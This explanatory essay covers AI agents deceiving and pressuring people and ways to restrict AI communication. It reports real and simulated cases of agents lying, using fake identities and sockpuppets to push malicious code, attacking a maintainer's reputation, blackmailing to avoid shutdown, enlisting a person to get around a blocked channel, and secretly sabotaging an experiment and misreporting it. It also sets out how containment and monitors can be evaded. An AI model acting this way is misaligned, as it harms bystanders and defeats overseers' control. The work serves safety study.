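The best-known early example dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported a test of GPT-4, then its newest model. Outside testers wanted to see whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. The model came up with the lie itself, but people operated the website for it, so the test didn't show that GPT-4 could do all this alone.

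### The July 2026 incident

Three years later, an agent spent a day and a half trying to deceive strangers. The AI Security Institute was testing how well seven models could break into computer networks. It set each agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for such tests. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

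These figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But the nine runs weren't nine independent decisions to go beyond the test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words connected with its challenge. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report, the agent found an unrelated project, apparently mistook it for part of the challenge, and proposed a change containing malicious code.

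Such a change takes effect only if one of the project's maintainers, who look after the code, accepts it. The agent researched the two maintainers and emailed them under invented names. It also created a second GitHub account, supposedly belonging to another programmer, to endorse the change. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) adds that the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it.

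Then somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, and planned to wait a few minutes before supporting the denial from its second account so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. From the second account, it wrote that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. It then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification".

The agent faked an independent check, as the criminals who defrauded Arup did with their video call. The deception failed this time because the discussion included people the agent didn't control. A maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

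AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers several cases close calls because only people's vigilance prevented harm. The run is good evidence that a model will try to manipulate people without being told to, but much weaker evidence that the model is good at it, since the agent failed to get its code accepted despite having 34.5 hours and several identities.

Nobody at AISI noticed the deception as it happened. On 28 July the security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine and investigated. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

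### What caused it?

Some of the causes that AISI lists explain how the agent was able to reach people. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, in order to measure the most that each model could do. And it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. (It has since tightened network access.)

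Other factors help explain why the agent used that access to deceive people. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agent to avoid social engineering, because AISI hadn't thought this clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. But the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent went outside those limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

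OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suspects that training is the cause, according to The Decoder. A model may recognise a hacking challenge as the kind of task for which training rewarded only success. It would then aim only for success, and the restraint it had learned on other tasks might not carry over. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without details of how the developers trained the model.

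### Did the agent know that the people were real?

When AISI published its report in August, it couldn't say how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" in its reasoning, as if the test's designers had invented them. If it believed this, its lies were more like bluffs in a game than attempts to deceive anyone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious change. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.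 They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

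Information about who would be hurt had no visible effect, while a direct order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 trials. As in the hospital example, this response suggests that the system was focused on completing its task more than on pursuing a hidden goal. It also suggests that the instruction AISI left out would have prevented much of the trouble. Still, a 12% failure rate is bad for such a blunt order, although the order appeared in the agent's own notes and the model might have followed it more reliably if it had come from an operator.

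The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, which means reaching conclusions partly because they allow the task to continue. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for doubting it. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

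This evidence comes largely from the model's answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. After investigating incidents in its own testing, Anthropic (2026) first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' statements alone didn't justify such a strong claim.

Anthropic also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to believe that the environment was simulated. A model can therefore mislead its overseers with a bad argument even if it didn't address the argument to them.

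The agent's beliefs matter for prevention because an honestly mistaken agent should stop when it learns the facts, and Mythos 5 did not stop when it learned them.

### Other models in the same position

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models in the replication, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in conditions where they answered, when asked, that it would harm a real person.

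Järviniemi and colleagues also reported a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, in which each model was given a hacking challenge and could attack someone who wasn't part of the challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that person in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or less.

These rates count attacks, which don't always involve manipulating someone. The researchers report separately that Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in about 6%. Both figures may be too low, because many of the model's runs ended early when it exceeded the amount of text it could handle.

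The low rates are also hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' better results may therefore partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but the reason it usually gave was that the attack faced practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fake, and it might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

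### The matplotlib case

Five months earlier, in February 2026, an agent in ordinary use had put pressure on another maintainer. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh explains that he did so because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it.

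The agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", including claims that he disputes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026). It then linked to the post in the discussion of its code and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder", as Willison reported at the time. It didn't hide that it was an AI agent or what it wanted. It tried to pressure him into approving its code by damaging his reputation.

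An anonymous person later came forward as the agent's operator and called the project a "social experiment". The AI Incident Database reproduces the statement and Shambaugh's analysis of it. The operator claimed to have given the agent very little supervision, mostly in replies of five to ten words, and to have told it to answer comments without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were complaining, the operator told it to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack.

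The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. So either the operator had asked for a combative agent, or the agent had made itself more combative while nobody was checking.

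Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He bases this partly on the attack coming eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence against a person doing all the work by hand, but weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who could message the agent at any time. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* reports that the operator has deleted the agent's machine and that its internal setup can't be recovered, so the question is unlikely to be settled.

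Shambaugh didn't give in, and the agent later posted an apology. The code would not have been merged anyway, because the project decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But the attack persuaded some bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. Commenters aren't a random sample of readers, but a maintainer with less experience of AI agents, or less time to publish a reply, might have found that pressure hard to bear.

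### Simulated overseers

Neither maintainer had the power to shut the agent down. Evidence about how agents treat people who do comes from simulations.

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenarios, a model managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody had suggested blackmail, but in one version Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Models from other developers also made such threats. Anthropic had deliberately given the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

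Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed nobody in the original scenario, did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signals for being in a test. At least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

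The same researchers describe an agent coaching a person to disclose confidential information. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, with instructions to do the right thing even when it was hard. It found evidence that the company was about to overstate the safety of a new model. It raised this with the people responsible and then with the company's leadership, who reviewed the concern and told it to drop the subject. After the launch, the employee who had run the evaluation resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive.

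The agent tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was frightened but seemed willing to act. It gave her the evidence, kept her updated on how outsiders were relying on the false result, and told her that a person could post in a channel closed to AI assistants. It helped her word her post as an innocent question about methods, and she posted it.

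This is a borderline case of manipulation. The agent's concern was legitimate, and it warned Jenny that she might lose her job. It also repeatedly told her it wasn't asking her to act. But it kept giving her reasons to act and ways to do it after she said she was afraid. It was also using her to get around a limit on its own communication.

Lynch and colleagues counted only runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, because they had no reliable way to score coaching automatically. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did in 1 of 20 each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, never did. A model that leaked nothing in 20 runs could still have a true leak rate as high as 16%.

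The researchers were looking for failures and chose the clearest transcripts to describe. They also revised the scenario while testing it on particular models, and at least one revision lowered the rate of leaks by Opus 4.5. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the models or predict how often leaks would happen at a real company. A second AI model played Jenny, so her decision to post is little evidence of what a real employee would do.

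In another of their simulations, closer to what Ruth faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project at a fictional Google DeepMind. It objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, but the project lead, Maya, decided to go ahead. The agent secretly changed a file so that the crucial step had no effect, and reported that the run had finished without errors. It admitted this only when Maya asked whether the run had used the approved settings.

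Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. Maya's precise question got a confession in that run, but an overseer shouldn't count on one. In another version, the agent invented the measurements the team expected, and Maya discovered the deception by comparing the model files. In a separate scenario about computer security, the agent falsely named a colleague as the approver of its changes, much as the hospital's agent did when it claimed Tomas had approved the migration.

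### How the cases compare

| Case | Were the people real? | What people had told the system | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker, 2023 | Yes | To get past a CAPTCHA | Outsider | Worker solved the puzzle |
| Blackmail, 2025 | No | Nothing about blackmail | Overseer | Varied by model |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Yes | To contribute code and not to stand down | Gatekeeper for the code | Maintainer didn't give in |
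| AISI, July 2026 | Yes | To solve a hacking challenge | Gatekeeper for the code | Maintainer refused |
| Coaching, summer 2026 | No | To drop the matter | Colleague | Colleague posted the question |
| False report, summer 2026 | No | To run the experiment | Overseer | Overseer found out by asking |

None of these cases fully matches the classic worry that an AI system will manipulate its own overseers for its own reasons. In the real cases, the agents were doing jobs that people had given them, and the targets had no authority over the agents. The simulations did include overseers, and some agents acted against clear instructions for their own reasons, but the people were fictional and researchers had designed the situations to tempt the models.

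I give the AISI incident the most weight. Its targets were real, AISI has the full transcripts, and no researcher was trying to provoke deception. The matplotlib case is closer to everyday use, but there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that a person directed or faked it.

### Were the agents just doing as they were told?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI chose the goal, opened the internet connection and switched off the filters. The operator in the matplotlib incident deployed a combative agent and told it not to ask for guidance. On this view, the incidents only confirm that careless people get bad results from powerful tools.

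Statistics on agents' failures give this view some support. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 reported incidents in which agents had caused real harm. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and the agent carried out its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as tests that would wipe a live database. An organisation that wants to prevent the most common accidents should probably review its database permissions before it addresses manipulation.

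But reported incidents are a biased sample, because people quickly notice a missing database but may never discover a successful deception. AISI discovered its incident through network traffic, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Some people also suspected that AI companies had staged or exaggerated their own incidents to make their models look powerful. According to The Decoder, this criticism is harder to make of AISI, a government body that had to admit its own embarrassing mistakes.

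Mitchell is right about who created the conditions, but AISI had asked its agents to break into a simulated network, not to lie to an unconnected programmer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour is appearing in several companies' models, even though the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. This suggests the behaviour is hard to train away.

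The conditions in AISI's case weren't so unusual. The matplotlib agent also had internet access, a broad goal and almost no supervision, and it was operating outside any test. The main difference was that AISI had disabled the filters against hacking. Those filters might well have stopped an attempt to plant malicious code, but they would be much less likely to stop an agent from telling Ruth that Tomas had approved its request, because nothing in that message looks like hacking.

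## How can an AI system's communication be restricted?

The maintainers whom the AISI agent targeted had nothing to do with its test, and the agent could contact them only because its machine had open internet access. An organisation can cut or limit such access without first finding out whether its AI system would misuse it. After the incident, AISI said that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

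Every restriction makes an AI system somewhat less useful. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) sort containment measures partly by how much they reduce usefulness. Light measures, such as a network firewall, are convenient enough for everyday work. Medium measures add modest burdens that a responsible team would probably accept. Heavy measures should contain even a superintelligent system, but leave it able to do very little.

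### No outside connection

The strictest arrangement, called an air gap, is to run the system on computers with no link to any outside network. The system can't email strangers, buy anything or copy itself to a machine elsewhere. It also can't look anything up online or use online tools, though its developers can give it stored copies of some websites. The hospital's agent could still write and test its migration code this way, but someone else would have to run the code on the live database.

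An air gap doesn't stop people from reading what the system writes, and the system is only useful if they read it. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap also doesn't protect the tests, monitoring or hardware on the system's side of the gap from interference. A disconnected system could falsify a safety test, and its overseers might then connect it to the internet because they believed the result.

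The same researchers worry about channels that nobody intended to create. A system might hide a message in an image, or vary its computation so that its power use forms a pattern. The message might also reach someone who doesn't know that a harmless-looking act, such as plugging in a cable, matters. These scenarios are speculative and involve very capable systems, and they are less pressing for an ordinary office than other problems.

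### Answers from a fixed list

A looser arrangement lets people receive answers, but only from a list they wrote beforehand. Suppose the hospital asks a system to choose among eight database suppliers. It can only name one of the eight, so it can't flatter Ruth, threaten her or claim that Tomas has agreed. But it also can't explain its choice, suggest a ninth supplier or mention that all eight have the same security flaw.

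If a restriction limits a system to sending one of *N* different messages, information theory shows that the system can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. A choice among eight answers carries at most 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 combinations.

Ordinary writing carries less information than its length suggests, because many of its letters are easy to guess and so add little information. The standard estimate, from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, is about one bit per letter for ordinary literary English. Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time, and in one passage the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right on the first try.

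| Output | Information |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight answers | 3 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits |
| A 3,000-character email in ordinary English | about 3,000 bits |
| Any sequence of 3,000 letters and spaces | about 14,000 bits |

The figure for the email is rough. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would put the email between 1,800 and 3,900 bits. Language models now allow a more direct measurement, because they are trained largely on the same guessing game. The average reported in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) works out at about 3.7 bits per token, the chunk of three or four characters that a model predicts at one time, which is again about one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of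 English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the number of bits per character keeps falling slowly as a text gets longer, at least up to about 10,000 characters, so a long report carries somewhat less information per page than a short email.

The last row applies to a system that doesn't have to write sensible English and could, for example, send a coded string to another computer. A filter that rejected anything but normal prose would remove most of that extra capacity.

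Limiting an AI system's messages to a few bits mainly helps an overseer by letting her examine every possible message in advance. Three bits allow only eight answers, which she can think through in an afternoon. There are roughly 2³⁰⁰⁰ ordinary-looking emails of 3,000 characters, so she can only judge the one that arrives.

### One wrong "yes"

Limiting the number of bits in an answer doesn't limit the harm it can do. Suppose that Ruth lets the agent answer only whether all the tests passed, and grants write access if it answers yes. Because she has decided in advance what a "yes" will lead to, a false one-bit answer puts unchecked records into the live system, just as the agent's persuasive message did.

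A fixed list of answers is therefore only as safe as the worst outcome a wrong answer on it could cause. If the hospital has already vetted all eight suppliers, the worst outcome is a mediocre database. If the question is whether a new AI model is safe to release, the worst outcome is the release of a dangerous model. Spot checks help little when one lie is enough to cause serious harm, because an overseer who checks a random 5% of the answers will miss a single false one 95% of the time.

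Harmless answers can also combine into a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine overseers who are confident that no message of up to 5 bits is dangerous, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the overseers can't judge the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking only questions that divide into parts, and verifying each part before asking for the next.

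Babcock and colleagues suggest limiting a system to answering a few yes-or-no questions and securely shuffling the answers before anyone sees them, so that the system can't encode a message in their order. In the extreme case, the reader of twenty answers would learn only how many were "yes". There would then be 21 possible results, or about 4.4 bits instead of 20. That is far safer, but few useful questions can be answered by such a count.

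Armstrong and O'Rourke built a complete proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, on fixed lists. They assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one message it could send would make people release it. The overseers leave any such message off the list.

The system also needs a reason to choose the best of the remaining answers. For example, if it has to name which of eight companies' shares will do best over the next week, it could get a reward of 1 for the best performer, 6/7 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. For a question without a measurable answer, such as which research project to fund, people could fund both the system's choice and a project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the system's choice turned out.

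The proposal assumes that people can recognise every dangerous answer when they write the list, and that the system optimises only for the reward for its current answer. A system that also optimised for later rewards could give individually harmless answers that were dangerous together.

### Free text to a few people

Most useful work needs explanations, so the next step is to let the system write freely, but only to a few named people. The hospital's agent could write only to Tomas. This protects the support worker at the database company, and it protects Ruth unless Tomas forwards her a message. But Tomas becomes a bottleneck for every question the agent has for anyone else.

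Babcock and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement because an organisation can screen and carefully train a small group, but they add that those few people could face extremely clever trickery. Overseers can reduce the system's advantage by not letting it accumulate information about them across runs. An agent that starts each job without last month's messages has no record of how Tomas writes or which deadlines worry him, though he also has to repeat things he has already explained.

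None of this removes any reason the system might have to mislead Tomas. Two theoretical designs try to remove such reasons by setting the system's rewards so that it gains nothing from manipulating its readers.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write at any length. It works like this:

1. Someone asks for a prediction, such as a company's profit next quarter.
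2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides what happens to the answer.
3. In a small share of cases, nobody ever reads it. An automated judge waits until the company announces its profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

If the answer stays hidden with probability *p*, the oracle's expected reward is

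*p* × (expected score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

An answer that persuades people to release the oracle can affect only the second term, which is always zero. The oracle does best by accurately predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It can't tell beforehand which answers will stay hidden, so it has to try equally hard to be accurate every time.

This arrangement also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes among the fundamental problems with oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 companies whose profits responded to published predictions. A company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. If a company would have made 6 without any prediction, then publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit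 to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to say 10.5, because

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

It would be exactly right, and it would have caused the result. The counterfactual oracle learned to output 6. In the simulation, its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

Whether this is a serious defect depends on the question. An investor wants to know the actual profit, but *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about dangers wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle predicts that the hospital's billing system will fail on Friday, and the staff read this and repair the system, the prediction was wrong but very useful.

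The oracle design can answer only questions whose answers can be scored automatically later. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden from them. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

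The argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the judge. For example, a judge that reads company profits from a news site is safe only if the oracle can't influence the site while its answer is hidden.

### A room where outside events bring no reward

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a system that can converse freely with one person, the operator. The two share a sealed room, and no information can leave while the door is shut. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends at once and the system gets zero reward for any remaining steps. It chooses its words only to maximise its reward in the current session.

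The system's rewards for that session are fixed before the operator can act in the outside world, so it gains nothing by persuading the operator to give it money, computers or power. This directly counters the usual argument that access to the outside world is useful for almost any goal.

The system has to learn how its rewards work, and it could get this wrong. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit all past sessions if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But the second belief would give the system a reason to trick the operator into having someone change the stored number later.

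Cohen and colleagues try to favour the first belief by penalising any model of the world that needs a lot of memory during a session. A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. They prove that, if the penalty is severe enough, the system will probably settle permanently on a model in which outside events don't affect its reward.

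The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is roughly that any sufficiently accurate model that includes such outside effects needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model that leaves them out. This is plausible, because keeping track of a room and the world around it should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone. The evidence is slight, though. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 journal version, compared the smallest successful neural networks for ten simple simulated tasks. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks, from a width of 20 for a task with two variables up to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, and one with three variables needed only 8. The paper presents these results as a sign that people can test the assumption, not as confirmation of it.

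The guarantee applies only once the system has settled on a safe model. Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism about the period before then. They expect the system to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also call the design "not remotely tractable", since the system would have to consider models of the entire world.

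The system can still deceive the operator inside the room. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so a correct answer earns more only if the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as a dangerous failure, because people could discover the mistake and try again, perhaps by asking in the next session for the best argument against the proposal. That seems too relaxed for some questions, since a wrong drug dose can kill a patient even if the system has no goals outside the room.

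They take blackmail more seriously. The system could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the system can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

I doubt that either design could be applied directly to the agents companies use now. Both need a system that pursues exactly the reward its designers specified and disregards anything after the session ends. Developers can choose the rewards used in training, but they can't yet confirm that the resulting model pursues those rewards and nothing else. An agent with a week-long job also has to take the following days into account. The designs are still useful for examining an ordinary deployment, because an overseer can ask what her agent would gain if she believed something false. The hospital's agent has much less to gain from misleading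 Ruth if the hospital judges it by an independent check of the records rather than by whether the migration finishes on time.

### Approved sites and recipients

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. The hospital could allow its agent to download software from two sites and email the database company's support desk. A firewall can enforce the list instantly, so the agent works at full speed and nobody has to read its messages. The agent can't contact strangers or open an account on a site that nobody thought to block.

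Somebody has to predict what the agent will need on the allowlist, and they will sometimes get this wrong. The agent then has to ask for an addition, which gives it another chance to mislead whoever decides. The allowlist also doesn't control what the agent tells the people on it. If the support desk is listed, the agent can still ask its staff to run the script that Ruth refused to allow.

Some sites, such as GitHub, host both downloadable tools and discussions among programmers. An allowlist that included all of GitHub would have let the AISI agent reach the maintainers. AISI could allow downloads but block logging in and posting, or it could keep its own copies of the tools and leave GitHub off the list.

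The software that enforces the limits can have flaws too. Babcock and colleagues looked at the major programs for isolating software from the rest of a computer and found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in all of them within the previous two years. They recommend several layers of different kinds of protection, with alarms that reveal when the system has broken through one. Two layers that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same flaw defeats both.

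Their approach therefore assumes that the layers won't share a weakness and that somebody will respond to an alarm before the last layer fails. They regard containment as a way to test AI systems safely while researchers develop systems that don't need it, and they agree with critics that it isn't a long-term solution.

### A person approves each message

When an organisation can't list every recipient in advance, it can let the agent draft messages to anyone and have a person approve each one. This gatekeeper has a large advantage over the recipient because they know who wrote the message. The maintainers couldn't be sure who was behind the emails they received. A reviewer at AISI would have needed no technical knowledge to stop an email that an AI agent had signed with an invented name.

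The reviewer has much less advantage against a false statement of fact. If the hospital's agent tells the support desk that all the tests have passed, a reviewer who hasn't seen the test log has no more reason to doubt it than the support worker does. Showing the reviewer the log next to the message helps, as does leaving out any argument from the agent for sending the message.

Reviewing 200 messages a day at two minutes each would take one person nearly seven hours, and approval fatigue would set in long before the end. An organisation can save time by approving standard wording once and letting the agent fill in only an invoice number and a date. For those messages, the agent is almost as restricted as if it were choosing from a fixed list.

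The operator of the matplotlib agent told it to answer comments without asking first. If the operator had been required to approve posts, they would at least have seen the attack on Shambaugh before it was published.

### Open access with live monitoring

The loosest restriction lets the agent contact anyone while software or people monitor it and can stop it. This preserves nearly all of the agent's usefulness, but the first harmful message will get through unless the monitor can hold messages before they are sent.

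If a monitor can only raise an alarm, the number of messages an agent sends before it is stopped is roughly its sending rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. At one message a minute, an agent stopped within an hour sends about 60 messages, and an agent stopped after three days sends 4,320. With a limit of five messages a day, it would send about 15 in those three days.

A volume limit is a good defence against mass emails and gives overseers time to notice a problem, but it does little against a few carefully chosen messages. The AISI agent concentrated on the maintainers of one project, so a limit of five emails a day would hardly have affected it.

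Monitoring also produces false alarms. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review 100 harmless actions, or, if the monitor blocks actions automatically, the agent is interrupted 100 times. Strict rules about a few easily recognised actions, such as creating an account or sending an email, would probably cause fewer interruptions than a general search for suspicious behaviour. They would also work when the agent's written reasoning is misleading, because the monitor doesn't have to judge that reasoning.

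### What AISI changed

Before July 2026, AISI used open access for its hacking tests and finer network controls for all its other evaluations. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

It then paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes. First, staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the simulated networks would get fine-grained controls. Second, new monitoring would track each evaluation as it ran and could flag or block actions outside the task. Third, test designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do in that case, and check that the intended solution worked.

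AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluations, and it describes the work so far as a first phase.

The changes make the tests less realistic. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI says it wants to keep as much realism as the tests need. That seems achievable for most of the agents' intended tasks, since downloading a hacking tool from a stored copy takes nearly the same skill as downloading it from the internet.

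A rule could require an agent to get a person's approval before it writes to a stranger, though AISI's August report doesn't propose one. Such a rule would be burdensome for an agent that answers customers all day, but it would be almost no burden in a test on a simulated network, where the agent has no legitimate reason to write to anyone outside.

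## Why are limits on communication hard to enforce?

A rule that agents need approval before they write to strangers protects people only if organisations adopt it, set it up correctly and keep following it. Commercial pressure, mistakes and boredom make this less likely. Even a perfectly enforced rule has to let the system communicate with somebody, or the system would be useless.

### Somebody has to read the answer

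If the hospital's agent can write only to Tomas but he forwards its summary to Ruth, the agent's argument still reaches her, and it now comes from a colleague she trusts. A firewall can control which addresses the agent writes to, but it can't control what Tomas does with the agent's messages.

After the system blocked a simulated agent's email, the agent coached Jenny. This shows that an agent may look for a person to relay its messages, but not that a real employee would agree to do it.

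Relaying a message probably makes it less persuasive. In the Science trials, a single written message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The agent can't answer Ruth's doubts if she sees only a forwarded summary, and Tomas may spot an error before he passes it on. The hospital could also ask staff to forward the test log instead of the agent's account of it. That works for facts that people can look up, but advice often has no log to forward.

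### Customers want connected agents

Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, shows how much people want agents that can act outside the chat window. It can browse the web, send emails and book travel. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse agents in about six weeks, and that a quarter of them use Muse every day. They mostly use it for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200.

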